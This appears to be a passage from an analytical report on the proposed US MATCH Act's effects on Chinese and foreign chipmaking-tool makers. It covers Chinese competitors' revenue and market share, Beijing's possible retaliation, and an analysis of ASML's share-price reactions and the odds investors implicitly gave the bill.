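
### Revenue and market share

Chinese toolmakers grew quickly in the first half of 2026 and much more slowly in the third quarter.

| | Revenue, January to September 2026 | Growth from a year earlier | Growth in the third quarter alone |
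|---|---|---|---|
| Naura | 31.5 billion yuan ($4.6 billion) | 15% | 1% |
| AMEC | 10.3 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) | 28% | 17% |
| Piotech (deposition tools) | 5.2 billion yuan ($0.8 billion) | 24% | 2% |

The Naura figures come from the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻's *北方华创：第三季度净利润同比增长5%* (2026), and the AMEC figures come from the same paper's *中微公司：第三季度净利润同比增长159%* (2026). The Piotech figures come from Securities Times' *订单规模扩大 半导体设备商业绩频报喜* (2026). SMEE does not appear to publish comparable results.

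Naura's revenue barely rose in a quarter when worldwide equipment billings rose 45%, according to SEMI (2026). The company says its orders kept growing but that shortages of certain materials delayed some deliveries. It does not name the materials or say whether export controls caused the shortages.

Revenue also lags demand at these companies. Piotech takes three to six months to deliver a tool, and customers typically test tools for another three to 24 months before accepting them, Yicai reports. So third-quarter revenue can reflect very few orders placed since the bill appeared in April. Orders are a better guide, and they have risen sharply. The Shanghai subsidiary of ACM Research, which makes cleaning tools, had a backlog of 17.1 billion yuan in late September, up 88% from a year earlier. Yicai attributes the growth in orders to AI, but some fabs may also have been preparing for a ban.

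Profits are harder to interpret. AMEC's net profit more than tripled, partly because of gains on shares it owns in other companies. Naura's gross margin fell from 41.4% to 39.4% because customers were still testing many of its new products and because it offered discounts to some large buyers, in effect accepting lower margins to win market share.

The best breakdown of that share is a 2025 one from China's semiconductor industry association, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. A comparable one for 2026 doesn't seem to be available yet.

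| Type of tool | Chinese companies' share of Chinese fabs' purchases, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Etching and deposition | Over 40% |
| Inspection and measurement | 25% |
| Lithography | 18% |
| **All tools** | **35%** |

The overall share was about 10% three years earlier, and Beijing's target for 2025 was 30%. The 18% share for lithography is mostly machines for older chips and packaging, so the Chinese share of immersion machines must be close to zero.

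The 35% figure may be slightly too high. SEMI puts China's 2025 spending on chipmaking equipment at $49.3 billion, and 35% of that is about $17 billion. Judging by their nine-month figures, Naura, AMEC, Piotech and ACM Research together took in roughly $9 billion that year. For the 35% to be right, smaller companies would have had to sell about $8 billion more.

Tom's Hardware also ranks Naura as the world's fifth-largest toolmaker, ahead of KLA. That is hard to believe, because KLA's revenue was about $12 billion in fiscal 2025, while Naura's was about $4 billion in the first three quarters of the year. In March 2026, the heads of Naura and YMTC and a founder of SMIC themselves called China's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak".

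### China's immersion scanners

SMEE announced an immersion scanner for 28 nm chips, the SSA/800, in 2023, but no fab has used it. The most advanced machine SMEE ships is a dry scanner for 90 nm-class chips.

Yuliangsheng, a newer Shanghai company affiliated with the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier, has got further. SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner by September 2025, according to *SMIC tests domestically developed immersion tool* (van Gerven, 2025), which cites the Financial Times. The newspaper compared the scanner to ASML's NXT:1950i, a 2008 model, and reported that SMIC aimed to use it on production lines from 2027.

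On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company had started making immersion machines. Reuters identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group in a story carried by The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Two state-owned shareholders set up Aishengna in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion). It has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE and shares an address with Yuliangsheng, so its machine may well be developed from the one SMIC tested.

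Aishengna planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. The machines can reportedly print each layer of a 28 nm chip in a single exposure and make 7 nm chips with multiple patterning.

The five machines still need testing, so "mass production" overstates their progress. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase pointed out that high-volume manufacturing depends on yield, overlay, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers. Aishengna has published no figures for any of these. ASML's best immersion machines process 330 wafers an hour with an overlay of 2.5 nm.

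DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines, whereas Reuters had said on 30 July only that the deliveries were planned for 2026. Even if DIGITIMES is right, the fabs received the machines to test them, not to make chips for sale.

| Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| China makes dry scanners for 90 nm-class chips | SMEE ships them |
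| Chinese fabs are testing immersion scanners | Press reports from unnamed sources, with no public showing of a machine |
| The scanners can make 28 nm chips, and 7 nm chips with multiple patterning | Press reports only, with no published results from wafers |
| Aishengna will make about 20 machines in 2027 | A production plan |
| SMEE sources over 90% of key components in its chip-printing machines in China | SMEE's own statement |

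*China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports SMEE's claim. The figure does not necessarily apply to Aishengna's immersion machine, and a scanner missing a tenth of its key components does not work. Tom's Hardware reports that Aishengna still imports many critical parts from Japan and that late deliveries of parts limited its 2026 output to about five machines. The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, reports that China's rival to ASML uses lenses from Zeiss, which also supplies ASML.

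The MATCH Act could therefore interfere with the plan for 20 machines. Aishengna's factory would be on the restricted list as a Chinese toolmaker's plant, so it would have trouble importing Japanese or German parts once those countries adopted matching rules. Under the substitute, it would have up to 300 days to stock up first. The fabs would also still need foreign photoresist, because Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the kind that immersion machines use, according to Tom's Hardware.

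Twenty Chinese machines would be far too few to replace the 70 or so that Chinese fabs probably bought from ASML in 2025. If each printed half as many good wafers as an ASML machine, the 20 would replace about ten of ASML's.

UBS thinks high-volume Chinese production is two to five years away, but in June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presents the July news as an embarrassment for that forecast, but five test machines are not commercial-scale production.

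### What Beijing has said

China's commerce ministry responded to the MATCH Act on 25 April, three days after the House committee approved it. The ministry said it would watch the bill closely and "resolutely take necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies (Malay Mail, 2026, from Reuters), but it did not name any. It also warned of damage to world trade and supply chains (Zhong, 2026, *China vows to protect Chinese companies against US export control bills*).

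China's next direct statement came in July, after reports that the Senate would put the bill into the defence package. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said that "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains served nobody's interest (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). He made no specific threat either.

China's sharpest recent warning was about US limits on remote access to AI chips, not the MATCH Act. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that on 17 November the commerce ministry promised "countermeasures" if the US persisted with the new limits. Since then, state media have given a lot of space to European objections. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) quotes the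 Dutch and EU complaints and reports that Dutch foreign minister Tom Berendsen insisted in Beijing on 25 November that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls. Retaliating against ASML now would undercut the Dutch government, which is lobbying against the bill more actively than any other.

### The half-domestic rule

China already has its own limits on foreign toolmakers' sales. Chipmakers seeking state approval to build or expand a fab must show that at least half of the equipment will be Chinese, three people told Reuters in December 2025, according to GDN Online. Daily Sabah's *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025) carried the same report. The government has not published the rule.

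The rule has large exceptions. The authorities grant waivers to advanced fabs, and Chinese companies cannot make enough lithography machines, as Tom's Hardware's *China tells chipmakers to use homegrown chipmaking tools* reports. Beijing therefore still tolerates the most foreign equipment in the fabs that the MATCH Act targets most directly.

The Next Web's *China sharpens criticism of US chip-equipment bill as Trump arrives in Beijing* says the rule threatens $18 billion a year of American sales. That is nearly everything Applied, Lam and KLA sell in China, and far too high an estimate of their losses. If Chinese toolmakers' share of equipment purchases in China rose from 35% to 50%, they would gain about $7.4 billion a year in sales at 2025 spending levels, partly at the expense of Japanese and European toolmakers.

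### Retaliation

China does not appear to have retaliated against any toolmaker over the MATCH Act. It has several ways to do so:

- **Supply-chain rules.** In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued Order No. 834, which allows legal action against companies that harm Chinese supply chains, according to The Next Web. A toolmaker that stopped servicing Chinese fabs could be a target.
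- **Trade investigations.** In September 2025 China opened an anti-discrimination probe that covers US limits on chipmaking equipment since 2022, as CTILS's *China launches anti-discrimination probe into relevant U.S. measures on integrated circuits* describes.
- **Minerals.** China has restricted exports of rare earths and of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and defence companies use.

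The third has a precedent in a dispute over chipmaking tools. Fortune (2024) reported that China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US on 3 December 2024, a day after the US expanded its Entity List. The ban applied to the US as a whole, and the toolmakers lost no Chinese orders because of it.

Chinese restrictions on rare earths threaten toolmakers more directly, since scanners and other tools use strong magnets that contain them. In October 2025 China announced controls that would have covered foreign goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It would have reviewed applications case by case when the end use was equipment for advanced chips. China suspended the controls after a deal between Trump and Xi. Such rules could affect ASML and TEL as easily as Lam.

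Decisions on both sets of mineral controls are due soon. On 9 November China extended the rare earth suspension by two months while the two governments negotiate a broader trade deal, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The suspension now ends on 10 January 2027, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). The suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban runs until 27 January, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

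If the MATCH Act passes in the defence bill, Beijing could retaliate within weeks by letting the suspensions lapse. But it might prefer to wait, because the bill would take months to affect ASML's or TEL's sales, and Chinese fabs would want to buy as much equipment as possible in that time. Cutting off toolmakers' materials would delay deliveries to those fabs.

China has also chosen targets other than toolmakers in its recent actions against the US. In August its commerce ministry, MOFCOM, answered American measures on telecoms and forced labour by announcing export controls on drones, an investigation into imported printers and other steps.

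### Would a ban cost foreign toolmakers China for good?

Critics argue that a ban would make Chinese fabs switch to Chinese tools sooner and never switch back. This is plausible because toolmakers improve a new machine largely by running it in a working fab, finding out which wafers it spoils and adjusting it. A fab that can buy a reliable Lam or TEL machine has little reason to lose wafers to a Chinese trial model. A ban would remove that option, giving the Chinese toolmaker both the order and the experience. TrendForce cites the Chinese outlet ICSmart, which expects short-term trouble for fabs followed by a stronger push for self-sufficiency.

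Supporters of the bill reply that China would replace foreign tools anyway. Their best evidence is the half-domestic rule, because it keeps out even foreign machines that the US would allow China to buy. AMEC's growth also supports their argument. The company claims that its sales have grown by an average of more than 35% a year since 2012 (杨, 2026, *中微公司前三季营收首破百亿，净利暴涨超241%*). Most of that period came before the October 2022 controls, and AMEC's growth of 28% so far in 2026 is below that average.

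But Beijing's policies may be a response to American ones. Reuters reported that the drive for self-sufficiency sped up after the US tightened its rules in 2023. If so, the half-domestic rule reflects both China's long-held aims and its reaction to earlier US controls.

The sales data since 2022 cannot establish whether export controls helped Chinese toolmakers gain market share. Their share rose from about 10% to 35% just as the US imposed its main controls, but the same years also brought heavy state funding and record spending on new fabs, and there is no comparable case without controls. Comparing types of tools doesn't help much either. Chinese companies have the smallest share in lithography, perhaps because scanners are the hardest tools to make or because fabs could still buy ASML's.

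The data show that foreign companies did not lose the Chinese market within three years of partial controls. If Chinese toolmakers had 35% of purchases in 2025, foreign ones still sold about $32 billion of equipment there. Advanced fabs that lost American suppliers in 2022 would be a better test of a full ban, but no public figures separate the fabs' orders to Chinese toolmakers from their orders to TEL.

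Foreign companies would lose some sales even without the bill, and any estimate of the damage also has to allow for this. Chinese toolmakers' share has risen by about eight percentage points a year. At that rate, it would reach about 75% in 2030, and a ban could then take away only the quarter still held by foreign companies. The rise will probably be slower, because Chinese companies have replaced the easier tools first.

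Foreign toolmakers are most likely to lose sales permanently in etching and deposition, where Chinese fabs already have domestic alternatives. The substitute mostly avoids that part of the market because it leaves many older fabs free to buy foreign etching tools. Its limits on parts would also slow the Chinese companies trying to replace ASML, at least until they found Chinese suppliers for the parts they now buy from Japan.

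## How share prices reacted

ASML's shares fell about 4% in Europe on 7 April 2026, the first day investors there could react to the MATCH Act. They rose almost 8% the next day, when the conflict between the US and Iran eased. Company results, demand for AI chips and news of a Chinese rival have since caused moves at least as large, so the bill's effect is hard to isolate.

### When investors could first react

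Amsterdam's first trading session after news of the MATCH Act was on Tuesday 7 April. Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Propose Crackdown on Chip Tool Sales to China* (2026) is time-stamped 6:59 pm UTC on Thursday 2 April, more than three hours after the Amsterdam exchange had closed. European exchanges then stayed shut on 3 and 6 April for Easter, as Zakomoldina reports in *ASML shares fall nearly 5% on risk of new US restrictions*.

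Press reports of that day's fall differ because journalists checked the price at different times. CNBC reported that ASML was down 2.6% shortly after noon in Amsterdam. Reuters reported that it was down 4.1%, at €1,114, less than an hour later, after falling as much as 4.7%.

Other reports put a fall on 2 April itself. *ASML (ASML) Stock Slides as Market Rises* (2026) recorded a 3.1% drop that day, but in ASML's US-listed shares, which were still trading when the news came out at about 3 pm in New York, an hour before the close. The shares had opened 4% down, as had chip stocks generally, and at their high had recovered almost all of that loss. They closed 2.9% below that high, while a fund of chip stocks finished close to its own high. This looks like a late reaction to the bill, although daily prices do not show exactly when the shares turned.

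The Tokyo stock exchange does not close for Easter, so Japanese investors could react on Friday 3 April, before those in Amsterdam. The Nikkei 225 rose modestly that day. On Monday morning, Tokyo Electron (TEL) was up almost 1%, according to RTTNews (2026).

### Price moves in April

The table shows percentage changes from one close to the next, except for TEL, whose figures are from early trading. Most of the figures come from the price-data site Stoculator. Its Frankfurt figures for ASML, which closely follow the Amsterdam price, are from *ASML Holding N.V. (ASME.DE) XETRA* (2026). Its New York figures are from *ASML Holding N.V. (ASML) NASDAQ* (2026), *Applied Materials, Inc. (AMAT) NASDAQ* (2026) and *Lam Research Corporation (LRCX) NASDAQ* (2026). The benchmark is a fund that holds a range of chip stocks, from *iShares Semiconductor ETF (SOXX) NASDAQ* (2026). KLA's figure is from StockStory's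 *KLA Corporation and Lam Research Shares Plummet* (2026), and TEL's second figure is from RTTNews (2026). Blank cells mean there is no reliable figure.

| | 2 April | 6 April | 7 April | 8 April | 16 April | 17 April | 22 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML, Frankfurt | −2.3 | Closed | −3.9 | +7.9 | −0.7 | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| ASML, New York | −3.1 | −1.0 | +0.2 | +8.8 | −4.8 | +3.5 | −1.0 |
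| Applied Materials | −1.5 | +1.2 | +0.5 | +8.9 | −1.1 | +1.8 | +2.3 |
| Lam Research | −1.6 | +1.0 | +1.7 | +9.9 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +2.8 |
| KLA | | | | +7.4 | | | |
| Tokyo Electron | | About +1 | | | Over +3 | | |
| Nikon | | | | | | | |
| Naura | | | | | | | |
| **Chip-stock fund** | **+0.3** | **+1.3** | **+1.1** | **+6.5** | **+1.0** | **+2.4** | **+2.6** |

### Separating the bill from the market

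Shares in one industry tend to rise and fall together. To isolate the effect of one piece of news, analysts usually estimate how a share would have moved anyway and subtract that from its actual move:

effect = ASML's change − β × the fund's change

Here β (beta) is the percentage by which ASML's shares normally move when the fund moves by 1%. Stoculator's closing prices from 30 January to 1 April give a β of almost exactly 1 for the US-listed shares, so the fund's change can be subtracted directly from ASML's. The two changes differed by less than 1.1 percentage points on about three-quarters of those 42 trading days, and never by more than 2.8.

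From the close on 1 April to the close on 7 April, ASML's US-listed shares fell 3.9% while the fund rose 2.7%, a gap of 6.6 points. On 2 April the gap was 3.4 points. The 6.6-point gap is too large to be ordinary variation, and the bill is the obvious explanation. Applied lagged the fund by 2.6 points and Lam by 1.7, which could easily be chance. Investors seem to have treated the bill mainly as a problem for ASML, even though the April version would have stopped many American sales too.

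This method may slightly understate the effect, because the fund holds toolmakers' shares and the bill could have lowered its price as well.

StockStory attributes the rebound on 8 April to easing tension between the US and Iran and the reopening of the Strait of Hormuz, which chipmakers rely on for shipments of gases and other materials. The rebound therefore had little to do with Congress. ASML rose about two points more than the fund that day, but Applied did the same, and Lam rose even more. Toolmakers as a group did well, so ASML's rise does not suggest that investors had stopped worrying about the bill.

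### The softer draft and the committee vote

The softer version of the bill had no clear effect on prices. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Considers Softening Proposed China Chip Tool Bill* (2026) covered Reuters' report of it on 17 April. Applied and Lam had the most to gain from the changes, but that day Applied lagged the fund and Lam barely beat it. An index from Nasdaq (2026) that gives each chip company the same weight rose 3.0%, more than either stock.

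ASML did better that day, but it was recovering from a fall after its quarterly results. ASML (2026) raised its sales forecast in those results, but its shares fell 4.3% in Frankfurt on 15 April, the day they were published, and its US-listed shares fell another 4.8% on 16 April. TEL's rise of more than 3% that morning came before Reuters' report, so it cannot have been a response to the softer draft.

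On 22 April, the day of the committee vote, ASML's US-listed shares fell 1.0% while the fund rose 2.6%, a wider gap than on any day in the two months before the bill. Applied and Lam roughly kept pace with the fund. We would expect this pattern if investors were reacting to the vote, because the substitute kept the ban on immersion machines but dropped most of the new limits on American companies.

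The timing also fits. At one point ASML's US-listed shares were 5.5% below their previous close. Its Frankfurt-listed shares never fell below their own previous close that day, so the US drop must have come after European trading ended, which was late morning in New York. When Frankfurt reopened on 23 April, ASML fell 1.8%.

But the vote had been on the calendar for days, and Reuters had already described the text, so the vote would be an odd cause of a 5% fall that mostly reversed within hours. Some other news about ASML may have caused the fall.

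The Tokyo market closed before the vote. The Nikkei set a record that day, which Jiji Press' *Nikkei Average Ends at Record High on Chip Strength* (2026) attributes to gains in the test-equipment maker Advantest and in SoftBank, which rose after a jump in its chip-design subsidiary Arm. GMT8 Press' *A broad semiconductor rally erupts as a RMB 600 billion leader surges* attributes a rally in Chinese chip stocks partly to the vote, because a ban would send more orders to domestic suppliers. It also cites the growing use of Chinese AI chips, so the rally is weak evidence that the bill helped companies such as Naura.

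### What odds did investors give the bill?

The fall on 7 April can be used to make a rough estimate of the bill's chances. If investors think the bill has a probability p of taking effect and would reduce ASML's value by L, the company's value should fall by p × L. Dividing the actual fall by L therefore gives p.

ASML's shares fell €45.60 in Frankfurt, from €1,159.40 at the close on 2 April to €1,113.80 at the close on 7 April. The company has about 382 million shares, according to *ASML Holding NV (ASML)*, so it lost €17.4 billion of its €443 billion market value. The fund rose 2.4% over roughly the same period. If ASML would otherwise have risen by as much, the bill reduced its market value by about €28 billion.

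The low case earlier in the report would cut ASML's operating profit by 14%. If a company's value is proportional to its profit, L is 14% of €443 billion, or €62 billion. Dividing €17.4 billion by €62 billion gives a 28% chance that the bill takes effect.

The table repeats this estimate alongside others of the lost profit. Sterling and Vifflin report JPMorgan's estimate, which is analyst Sandeep Deshpande's upper limit for the fall in earnings per share. Bank of America's comes from *What is MATCH Act and what it means for ASML?*, a summary of an Investing.com article.

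| Profit lost if the bill takes effect | Value lost (L) | Implied chance, from the €17.4 billion fall | Implied chance, adjusted for the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (JPMorgan) | €44 billion | 39% | 63% |
| 14% (low case) | €62 billion | 28% | 45% |
| 16–17% (Bank of America) | €73 billion | 24% | 38% |
| 25% (high case) | €111 billion | 16% | 25% |

Seven of the eight results are below 50%, so investors probably thought in April that the bill was more likely to fail than to take effect. The figures are too rough to show more than that, mainly because the calculation is based on the assumption that ASML would lose the profit forever.

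The House versions of the bill would expire after five years. If ASML lost €2.7 billion to €4.8 billion of gross profit a year from late August 2027 to the end of 2031, and paid tax at about 17%, the total loss after tax would be €10 billion to €17 billion. ASML lost more than that in market value on 7 April alone, so even certainty that the bill would become law would not explain the whole fall. Either investors feared a longer loss, perhaps because Congress could renew the law or Chinese fabs might not come back to ASML, or they overreacted or sold for some other reason.

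The method also measures only the change in the odds. A House committee had already recommended countrywide controls on older immersion machines, so some investors may have expected a bill like this before it appeared. If they had put its chances at 10%, a result of 28% would mean they raised that estimate to 38%.

The estimate is of little use for judging the bill's chances now, because the April news came long before congressional leaders reportedly agreed to put the measure in the defence bill.

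### What analysts told investors

Most analysts recommended ASML shares despite the bill. On 7 April, 36 rated them a buy or equivalent, five a hold and three a sell or equivalent, according to FactSet figures that Zakomoldina cites. Citi said it viewed the prospect of new restrictions "negatively".

Analysts disagreed about how much ASML would lose. Michael Roeg of Degroof Petercam expected sales to fall by a single-digit percentage. Bank of America estimated that a full ban on immersion machines and servicing would reduce revenue by 14% to 15%, before counting any higher sales outside China. Deshpande did allow for such sales. He said chipmakers elsewhere would expand to replace lost Chinese output, but not by enough to make up for ASML's lost business in China.

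Ben Barringer of the wealth manager Quilter Cheviot told CNBC to expect a hit of around 5%. He reasoned that the older machines in question made up 10% to 15% of ASML's sales and that about half of those went to China. His estimate is almost certainly too low for the April bill, because immersion machines sold to Chinese fabs made up at least a sixth of ASML's total sales in 2025.

Stéphane Houri of ODDO BHF, a bank, warned of a "geopolitical overhang", meaning uncertainty about the bill could hold down ASML's share price for months. He also thought ASML's orders might rise at first as Chinese fabs bought machines before a ban.

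AllMind's summary of the Bernstein note includes no rating or price target for ASML. In a separate note on Huawei, Bernstein recommended buying SMIC's shares, its clearest known recommendation on a company affected by the bill.

### ASML's shares since April

ASML's shares rose in the two months after the bill appeared. By 15 June they were at €1,640 in Frankfurt, according to Twelve Data's *Historical data* (2026), 47% above their close on 7 April. Shares in other chip equipment makers rose too, with Lam's up 73% over the same period and TEL's more than doubling in the first half of the year. Baumgartner's defence-bill amendment is dated 16 June, after this rise.

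Chip stocks fell sharply in Tokyo on 16 July, the day after news that the Senate's defence package would include the MATCH Act, but the bill was probably not the cause. Adnkronos' *Nikkei Average Falls on Chip Share Rout* (2026) describes a worldwide fall in technology shares and quotes a securities official who thought foreign investors were moving into other industries. The memory maker Kioxia lost 15%, although a bill that held back its Chinese competitor YMTC should, if anything, have helped it. A similar sell-off took place on 2 July, before the Senate news, according to Jiji Press' *Nikkei Average Down over 1,700 Points on Chip Sell-Off* (2026).

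Investors reacted much more strongly to a possible Chinese competitor. ASML's shares fell about 10% in two days in late July after reports that Aishengna was starting to produce immersion machines, according to Sterling in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*. The fall reduced ASML's market value by more than €60 billion, over three times the loss on 7 April, even though Aishengna planned to make only five machines in 2026. One reason may be that a successful competitor could take sales from ASML permanently, in China and perhaps elsewhere, while Congress could still reject or weaken the bill.

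ASML's shares had fallen more sharply on earlier news about export controls. In July 2024 they dropped 11% in a day after Bloomberg reported that the US was pressing for tougher limits, according to AJOT's *ASML Falls as Outlook Clouded by Risk of US Export Curbs*. That fall is also hard to interpret, because ASML gave a disappointing sales forecast at about the same time.

News about AI demand can move ASML's share price about as much as the bill did. On 28 April, its US-listed shares fell 3.3% after a report that OpenAI had missed its user and revenue targets, according to finanzen.at's *Why ASML Holdings Fell Today* (2026).

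By 2 December ASML's US-listed shares were at $1,332.50, according to *ASML Holding NV ADR (ASML)* (2026). That was 2% below their price the day before the bill appeared and more than a quarter below their mid-June level. The midpoint of ASML's 2026 sales forecast rose 22% in the eight months after the bill appeared, so investors were paying less for each euro of expected sales than before.

The MATCH Act's progress in Congress and the dispute with the Dutch government in November may have helped lower ASML's share price, but so may Chinese competition and doubts about AI spending. If the Act had a large effect, dropping it from the defence bill should raise ASML's shares more than other chip stocks. The first chance to test this came on 8 December, with reports that Ruben Gallego had warned the Act might have to wait until 2027.
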